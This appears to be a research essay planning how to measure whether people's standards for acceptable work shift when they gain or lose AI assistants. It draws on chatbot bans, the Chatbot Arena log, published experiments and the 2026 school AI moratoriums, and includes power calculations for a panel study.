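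Over shorter periods, other changes can hide a rise in users' standards. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its usefulness and competence each rose by 0.14 points a session, while their ratings of how appropriate its answers were stayed flat. Rising standards alone should lower people's ratings of an unchanged chatbot, so perhaps participants were learning to use it, or starting to trust it, faster than they became more demanding. Participants in two of the three groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but every group used a chatbot, so it's unclear whether the chatbot was the reason.

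In chat logs, people's habits appear to change little. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The changes across all users together were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Stable habits are only weak evidence of stable standards, though, because people can write the same kind of request for months and still grow harder to please. Returning voters on Arena did become harsher.

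Some changes show up only over a longer period. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.33 and then to 6.87, while both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI weakened. The first rise wasn't statistically significant, so a study that stopped after two surveys could have missed the trend. The study had no comparison group and measured dependence rather than standards, but standards could plausibly change as slowly.

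So $k$ could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 20% a week. If people adapt as quickly as in the study of warm and cold chatbots, they would close about two thirds of the gap during a four-week ban. If they close only 1% of it a week, their standards would shift by less than a point. Finding no change during a ban is therefore evidence against fast adaptation, but only very weak evidence against slow drift.

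### Why losing an assistant may not undo its effect

Even if people adapt equally fast in both directions, a short ban reverses only part of the effect of a long exposure. With $k$ at 5% a week and an assistant that improves quality by 20 points, a year of use raises the standard by 18.6 points. If quality then falls back to its old level for four weeks, the standard drops by 3.5 points. A researcher who took that drop as the whole effect of using the assistant would underestimate the effect by a factor of about five.

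The quality people see may not fall all the way back either. People who lose ChatGPT still read text that others wrote with AI, and they remember what a good answer looked like. If the quality they see drops by only half as much, their standard falls by about 1.6 points in four weeks. Someone who postpones a kind of work until the assistant returns sees no new examples of it, so in this model their standard for that work doesn't fall.

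People may also adapt faster to improvement than to decline. If they close 5% of the gap each week after an improvement but only 1% after a decline, the same ban lowers the standard by just 0.7 points. A launch and a ban would then give very different estimates for the same assistant, and both could be correct.

Some evidence suggests that different effects of AI fade at different rates. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on creative tasks with 61 students and surveyed them again 30 days later. Without ChatGPT, students' creativity returned to its earlier level, but the ideas of those who had used it remained more alike. The study was small and measured what people produce, not what they accept. Still, it shows why an assistant may have caused a change even if the change persists after the assistant is gone.

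### When another try costs more

Economists who study search can explain why people accept worse work during a ban even if what they value hasn't changed. Someone who wants a good draft can keep the best one so far or spend time, effort or money on another. It makes sense to stop when the likely improvement isn't worth that time, effort or money.

Suppose the quality of each new draft is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each try costs $c$ in the same units. If the best draft so far has quality $x$, a new one beats it with probability $1-x$, and by an average of $(1-x)/2$ when it does. The expected gain is therefore $(1-x)^2/2$. The cut-off $x^*$ is the quality at which this gain equals the cost:

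$$\frac{(1-x^*)^2}{2} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

Suppose another draft takes little effort with an assistant, $c$ = 0.02, so the cut-off is 0.8. If losing the assistant makes each try take four times the effort ($c$ = 0.08), the cut-off falls to 0.6. The person then stops after 2.5 tries on average instead of 5, and the average quality of the final draft falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The cut-off falls almost as far, to about 0.62, if drafts get worse instead, so that none can score above 0.8 while $c$ stays at 0.02.

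In this account, the standard falls as soon as people lose the assistant and recovers as soon as it returns. This may have happened to the student in the diary study by Oh and colleagues who stopped perfecting her English emails. Another participant, looking up equipment without an assistant, decided that the search wasn't worth the time. A third worked overtime instead, so losing access doesn't make everyone settle for less. In laboratory search tasks, people usually stop earlier than is optimal under the formula, perhaps because searching takes mental effort as well as money. Researchers therefore can't work out how burdensome another try is just from the minutes it takes.

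Adaptation and higher costs should produce different patterns over time. Using the illustrative figures above, the table shows the change in the lowest quality people accept, on a 100-point scale, in their own work and in items researchers prepared.

| | Own work, end of first day | Own work, after four weeks | Prepared items, after four weeks | Own work, end of first day back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
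| Another try costs four times as much | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptation to quality 20 points lower, 5% a week | −0.15 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 |

Prepared items separate the two explanations because participants lose nothing by rejecting one. The wording of the question still matters. If researchers ask "would you send this as it stands?", people may imagine having to fix the text themselves, which is harder during a ban. Telling them that a better version would take no effort isn't enough, because at $c$ = 0 the formula gives a cut-off of 1, so a perfectly rational person would reject anything less than perfect.

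A better question would describe the same alternative every time. For example, researchers could say that a colleague will write a new version by tomorrow, with no work or expense for the participant, and ask whether the participant would rather use this one now. A ban doesn't change that choice, so the answers shouldn't change just because a new version has become harder or more expensive to get.

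If a ban makes each try take more effort, people may at first accept worse results without lowering their standards, but over a long ban their standards could drop too. In Simon's account, which *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* follows, people lower their aspirations when good options have been hard to find. Someone who has settled for rough drafts for months may come to see them as normal. Researchers could detect this by continuing to measure what people accept for several weeks after the assistant returns, when trying again takes little effort.

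### Frustration and lost skill

Even when people judge prepared items, frustration could affect their answers. Participants in the diary study found working without an assistant frustrating, and a frustrated person might reject a mediocre text out of irritation or accept it just to finish the survey. Unless work is piling up, frustration should be strongest in the first days and then fade, while drift should grow, so an effect that starts large and disappears within days is unlikely to be drift.

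How much people miss a chatbot is weak evidence of their standards. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less. During a ban, such people might complain loudly about losing a chatbot even though its answers no longer impress them.

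Someone who has relied on an assistant may also be unable to do good work without one, or may give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with three experiments and 1,222 participants. Some people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with an AI that could give them the answers, and then lost it without warning. Others worked without AI throughout. Everyone then got three more questions, which they could skip or answer wrongly without penalty.

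| Last three questions | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but 6 of the 191 with it, since people with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested people's ability beforehand, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The difference was significant for reading, where they also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

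People in these experiments used AI for only about ten minutes, so the model's slow adaptation can't explain the results. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fast assistant changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. In the search model, another try would then seem to take more effort, so people would accept worse work from themselves even if their idea of good work stayed the same.

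*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) suggests that some loss of skill is temporary. In each session, people judged whether items were fake, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Over four weeks, their accuracy immediately after using the AI declined steadily. Their accuracy at the start of each session showed no similar decline, so they seem to have recovered between sessions. If people also regain skill during a ban, the ban's effect on their own work should shrink over the weeks.

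Lost skill can also affect verdicts on prepared items, because people who have stopped checking text may overlook its flaws. Researchers can test for this by planting mistakes in the items. If people notice as many mistakes as before but accept more of the texts in which they noticed one, lost skill is a poor explanation for the higher acceptance rate.

People may also value their own work more when they do it without help. Several participants in the diary study said that work done with AI didn't feel like their own, and they took more pride in what they wrote without it. During a ban, someone might keep a clumsy paragraph because they're proud of having written it. That pride wouldn't affect how they judge other people's texts.

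### Different tasks and different people

People who lose an assistant may choose different tasks, as some of the diary study's participants did when they put work off. The mix of tasks can also change while people have access. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Bing Copilot users narrowed their range of uses by roughly 10–30% over time. If users keep the uses that work well and drop the rest, they will accept a larger share of answers without becoming less demanding. A ban or a long outage could interrupt this narrowing, and people might try different uses again afterwards. Researchers who measure acceptance from chat logs should therefore compare the same kind of task before and after the interruption, or rely on prepared items.

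Lost access can also change who answers a survey. Suppose half of a panel is strict and rejects 30% of the items, while the other half is lenient and rejects 10%, for an average of 20%. If a fifth of the strict half stops answering when a ban begins, the average falls to 18.9%. This looks like a small fall in standards, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person only with themselves removes the error in this example, but the result can still be biased if the people who leave would have changed more than those who stay.

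Such losses are common in the longer studies. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 15.7% of the people assigned to a chatbot dropped out or missed sessions, compared with 10% of those without one. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but the figures for that test are consistent with comparing only the three chatbot groups. *Tailored to you* analyses only people who finished all five sessions, about 90% of those who started.

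During a ban, the heaviest users may have the least time to answer surveys because their work takes longer. Paying participants for each completed survey, whether or not they can use a chatbot, would keep more of them in the study. Researchers should also check whether people who drop out had stricter standards or used chatbots more than those who stay.

### The return and the ban's own message

When a chatbot comes back after a ban, people may rate its answers generously because they are pleased to have it back. This is hard to tell apart from adaptation, because someone whose standard fell during the ban would also rate generously at first and become stricter as they got used to the chatbot again. Researchers can help separate the two by having participants rate prepared texts that the returning chatbot didn't write and whose source they don't know. Pleasure at having ChatGPT back should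 have little effect on how people rate an unlabelled report by a human consultant, but a lower standard for reports would make them rate it more generously.

In Kirk and colleagues' study, the warm chatbots' advantage was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. Researchers who stop measuring a day or two after access returns could therefore mistake a brief reaction for a lasting change.

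A ban also affects how people see the product. After an official warning like the one that came with Italy's ban, people may look harder for errors or reject AI answers on principle. That would make them harsher, while adaptation to worse work should make them more lenient. If the warning raised rejections by 4 percentage points and adaptation lowered them by 4, researchers would find no effect and might conclude that assistants don't influence standards.

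A comparison country doesn't fully separate the effect of losing access from the effect of the official warning that comes with a ban. Its residents may read the same news, but they have less reason to take it personally. Researchers could label each text as a chatbot's work for half the participants and as a person's for the other half. If the ban makes people harsher only about texts with the chatbot label, the warning has probably changed their view of chatbots. A change that is equally large under both labels is more likely to reflect their standards for the texts themselves. Comparing a ban with a technical outage of similar length would be a better test, because an outage removes access without an official judgement that the chatbot is unsafe, but outages rarely last long enough.

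## A study of standards, planned with numbers

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that directly measured people's standards before and after a chatbot ban, outage or launch, though a few come close.

### The closest existing studies

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) studied Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people answer each other's questions. Eighteen of its communities had banned AI-written answers by April 2023. Relative to similar communities without a ban, the number of questions rose by 13%, and the share that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. The asker decides whether to accept an answer, so acceptance is a real judgment of quality. But the fall could mean that answers came more slowly without AI, that they were worse, or that people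 had started to expect more. After the bans, people wrote longer answers and put more effort into them, which would take more time. The bans also removed AI text from the sites without taking chatbots away from anyone, so they are weak evidence about the effect of using one.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared courses before and after ChatGPT's release, according to how much of the grade depended on work that students could do with AI. Effects on grades and student satisfaction were small and varied with assumptions about the pandemic. Flat grades, like flat satisfaction scores, could hide two offsetting changes, such as better essays and stricter marking.

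### What the Chatbot Arena log can show

The Arena log can't be used to study Italy's ChatGPT ban, because the "both are bad" button appeared only on 29 April 2023, a day after ChatGPT came back. But it does cover Claude's European launch on 14 May 2024, since it runs until 14 August 2024. NBC Chicago reported that Norway, Switzerland and Iceland got Claude at the same time as the EU.

The log doesn't record voters' countries, but it does record the language of each question. German is probably the best choice for the affected group, because Germany, Austria and Switzerland all got Claude on the same day. Spanish and French are also widely spoken outside Europe. With votes on English questions as the comparison, the regression would be

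$$B_{iplt} = \alpha_{pl} + \phi_t + \beta\,(German_l \times After_t) + \varepsilon_{iplt}$$

$B_{iplt}$ equals 1 if vote $i$, on frozen pair $p$ in language $l$ and week $t$, is "both are bad". $\alpha_{pl}$ is a fixed effect for each pair in each language, so $\beta$ compares changes in verdicts on the same models. Rejections had been rising at similar rates for German and English questions, by 1.59 and 1.53 points a month over the whole log, according to Chen and colleagues. Korean would be a poor comparison because its rejections rose by 3.75 points a month.

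The comparison is imprecise even without allowing for shared shocks. About 427,000 votes on frozen pairs were cast within three weeks of the launch. If German had its usual share of 2.8%, about 6,000 of these were German votes cast before the launch and another 6,000 were German votes cast after it. That gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only an effect of 2 points or more. If the launch led one German voter in twenty to start using Claude, those voters would have to become stricter or more lenient by an average of 40 points to produce a 2-point effect.

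The true share may be smaller, because Arena's voters had been able to use Claude on Arena itself since May 2023. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* reports that European developers had also been able to build on Claude since the beginning of 2024. Language is also a poor substitute for country, because many Europeans write to chatbots in English, so some of the people who gained access would be in the comparison group.

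The timing is just as bad, because OpenAI's GPT-4o reached Arena the day before Claude's launch, and rejections on frozen pairs rose by 4.95 points (standard error 0.91) across all languages. If German voters reacted a fifth more strongly to GPT-4o than English-speaking voters did, that alone would produce a spurious effect of about 1 point. Arena's developers had also made a major change to the voting page four days before Claude's launch. The reanalysis would take an afternoon and could be useful practice, but neither a positive nor a null result would be convincing.

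### A standing panel

Researchers can only get data from before an unannounced ban if they are already measuring when it starts. They would need a standing panel of people in several countries who judge work every month, whether or not anything happens. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking the same people to rate fixed answers at intervals.

Each month, participants could judge 20 AI answers, 10 pieces of other people's work and 5 short texts they had written at least six months earlier. They would be told the source of a text only in a separate test of labels. For each item, they would choose between using it now and getting a colleague's new version tomorrow, at no cost to themselves. Researchers would plant mistakes in some items to measure how closely participants read.

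The study uses a fixed bank of 240 answers. Each person sees 20 a month and none of them again for a year, because people who saw the same 20 every month would soon remember their earlier verdicts. Every answer appears equally often in every country and every round. The bank should stay secret, since participants might discuss published answers.

Some items should show two answers. Participants would say which is better and, separately, whether each is good enough. If they still choose the better answer as often as before but accept fewer answers, inattention probably doesn't explain the drop.

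Researchers could measure exposure by adapting the browser extension used in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment is described below. The extension checked participants' lists of recent ChatGPT conversations, which include those on their phones. It wouldn't detect use of other assistants on phones, so the panel would also need a short survey about use.

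A monthly round could fall on the second day of a four-week ban or on the last. Researchers should therefore add weekly rounds in every country as soon as a ban begins and continue them for two months after access returns. Before any event, they should publish an analysis plan that includes the main outcome, the comparison countries, the date of the main measurement and what counts as an event. Otherwise they could choose from dozens of combinations of these after seeing the results.

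### How many people the panel needs

The Arena trend gives a rough idea of the effect to plan for. If the trend came entirely from people's use of assistants, and losing access for four weeks only paused it, rejections would end up about 1.6 points lower than without the ban (1.71 × 28/30.4). The effect could be larger if standards fell during the ban, and smaller if much of the trend had other causes.

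A difference-in-differences estimate combines four shares, one for each country before and during the ban. If each is based on $n$ independent votes, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 4\,p\,(1-p)}{(g\,\delta)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the usual share of rejections, $\delta$ is the effect of fully losing access and $g$ is the exposure gap. The value 1.96 is for a 5% significance test, and 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With $p$ = 0.171, $\delta$ = 0.0157 and $g$ = 1, the formula gives about 18,000 votes in each of the four cells. If the exposure gap is only 30%, the effect to detect shrinks to about 0.5 percentage points, and each cell needs about 200,000 votes.

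These figures assume that researchers collect all the votes at the end of the ban. If they spread the votes evenly over the four weeks, the average effect is half as large and they need four times as many votes.

Votes from the same person aren't independent, because some people are stricter than others. With $m$ votes per person, researchers must multiply the number of votes by the design effect:

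$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If $\rho$ is 0.12 and each person judges 20 answers, the design effect is 3.28, so 18,000 votes become 59,000.

A panel avoids most of this problem because it compares people with themselves. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.12 is lasting strictness, which cancels out, and 0.02 is mood and other things that change between rounds. The number of people needed in each country is then $n\,(0.02 + 0.88/20)$, or 6.4% of $n$. The 0.10 and 0.02 are guesses that a pilot study should replace.

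| Sample needed | Everyone loses access | Exposure gap of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent votes per cell | 18,000 | 200,000 |
| People per cell, new people each time | 2,950 | 32,800 |
| People per country, same people each time | 1,150 | 12,800 |

If a fifth of participants drop out, the study needs about 1,440 people per country at the start instead of 1,150. Recruiting only regular users would help most, because it would widen the exposure gap.

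More participants don't reduce the uncertainty from national shocks. If national events typically move a country's rejections by 1 point, a study of a single ban can reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 points or more, even with unlimited participants and comparison countries. Detecting 1.6 points with 80% power requires a total standard error of at most 0.56, which would take at least four separate bans. Shared shocks also add uncertainty in the Arena data, where the standard error of the monthly trend grows from 0.07 to 0.18 once Chen and colleagues allow for events that affect all votes in the same week.

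The months without any event show how much each country's verdicts normally vary, so researchers will know before a ban whether they have any chance of detecting its effect.

### Possible results and what they would mean

The table compares the country that loses access with the others. "Prepared items" means the AI answers and other people's work.

| Result | Most plausible reading |
| --- | --- |
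| Rejections of prepared items fall over several weeks and recover slowly after access returns | Using assistants had kept standards up |
| Rejections of prepared items rise over several weeks and fall slowly after access returns | Using assistants had kept standards down |
| Rejections change only for texts labelled as AI | The ban changed people's opinion of chatbots |
| Rejections and the share of planted mistakes that people notice change together | People are reading more or less closely |
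| People immediately accept rougher new work from themselves, but verdicts on prepared items stay the same | Improving their own work takes more effort |
| Verdicts change only on people's own old texts | Their standard for their own work has changed, or they feel differently about writing without help |
| People who never used assistants change as much as users | News, another national event or a change in what everyone reads |
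| No change, although use fell sharply | Standards don't adapt quickly, but slow drift is still possible |
| No change, and use hardly fell | No evidence either way |

Real results will probably be a mixture. For example, people might read less closely but also raise their threshold for acceptance, so total rejections stay the same. Researchers should report verdicts separately for the items in which people noticed the planted mistake. They should also report "no change" only if the confidence interval excludes an effect of the size they planned for, because a non-significant result alone doesn't rule one out.

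### Randomised access

Researchers who randomly assign access to an assistant don't have to worry about national shocks or why a regulator acted. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) did this with 211 students at Middlebury College in the US. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only students in half the rooms could use AI. About a week later, everyone took another test and wrote another essay without AI.

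Permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 65.9 percentage points. With a difference in exposure that large, the formula gives about 41,000 votes per cell instead of 200,000. Students with access scored 7.2 points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.068). Graders also rated their essays higher both times.

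None of this measures the students' standards, but one result shows why self-ratings can't replace a direct measure. Students with AI rated their own knowledge about the same as the others did, although they did better on the test. Perhaps they had come to expect more of themselves, or perhaps they hadn't noticed that they knew more. Contractor and Reyes could have separated these explanations by asking everyone to judge the same few essays in both sessions. Even then, 35 minutes with an assistant is too short to reveal a slow change in standards.

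The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is much closer to a ban. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US and asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% complied fully.

Participants in the two-week group became less lonely and saw more people. Their satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations relative to the other group, though not quite significantly (p = 0.053). If assistants make people expect too much of their friends, giving up assistants should raise satisfaction in this way. But participants also spent more time together and asked each other for help, which may have made the interactions themselves better.

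Like other studies in which people give up AI, this one included only those willing to do so, in this case for $40 a week. Dropout also differed between the groups, with 86% of the two-week group finishing compared with 74% of the other. Two weeks after the experiment, people in the two-week group still reported using AI less, so researchers studying what happens when access returns must measure use instead of assuming it recovers.

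A four-week version with the panel's questions looks feasible. If 80% of participants comply, the panel formula gives about 1,800 people per group. Paying one group $40 a week for four weeks would cost roughly $290,000, plus the surveys. I would run this experiment before relying on a ban. It could show whether losing an assistant changes ordinary users' standards within a month, and the panel could then test whether a real ban has a similar effect on people who would never have volunteered.

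### The 2026 school bans

Two large bans are already in force. On 1 September 2026, Los Angeles officials announced that software now blocked generative AI on the school district's student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The restriction covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policy (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). New York announced a one-year pause in AI use by students up to and including eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. The pause affects about 600,000 children, but high schools may still allow limited use (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*).

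These bans last much longer than Italy's, and the Los Angeles one surprised even the school board. New York also has a sharp age limit, so researchers could compare the change among eighth-graders with the change among ninth-graders, then subtract the same difference in a city without a ban. This would remove anything that affects all of New York's pupils equally and the usual effects of starting high school.

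The effect of New York's new limits on screen time would still be mixed with that of the AI ban, because both began together and apply to the same grades. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that middle-school pupils may now use individual devices for at most 45 minutes a day in class. If their standards for written work change, it may be because they write more by hand. Los Angeles may have a similar problem, since Blume (2026) describes its moratorium in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* as another move to limit classroom technology.

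The exposure gap is probably small, because pupils do much of their homework at home, where they can still use chatbots on their own devices (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*). At Arena's rate, ten months without any assistant would change rejections by 17 points, so if the ban reduces use by only 10%, the access effect would be 1.7 points. That is about the same as the effect of a complete four-week loss, and by the panel formula about 1,000 pupils per city would be enough. But this assumes that drift continues at the same rate all year and that children change as fast as Arena's voters. Over ten months, two cities' schools can also diverge for many other reasons.

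The most serious problem is that the bans have already begun, so there is no baseline unless someone measured pupils' standards before September. Schools may still have old essays and grades, but these show what pupils produced and how teachers judged it, not what pupils thought was good enough.

The end of New York's pause is therefore a better opportunity than its start. Researchers could begin measuring in early 2027, in New York and in cities whose policies seem stable, and continue after access returns. They shouldn't count on the announced end date. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and its schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The city could just as easily extend the current pause. Even if it does, this year's eighth-graders will enter high school in September 2027 and gain whatever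 access high schools allow. Researchers should take the baseline before the summer holidays, because pupils are free to use chatbots all day during the break.
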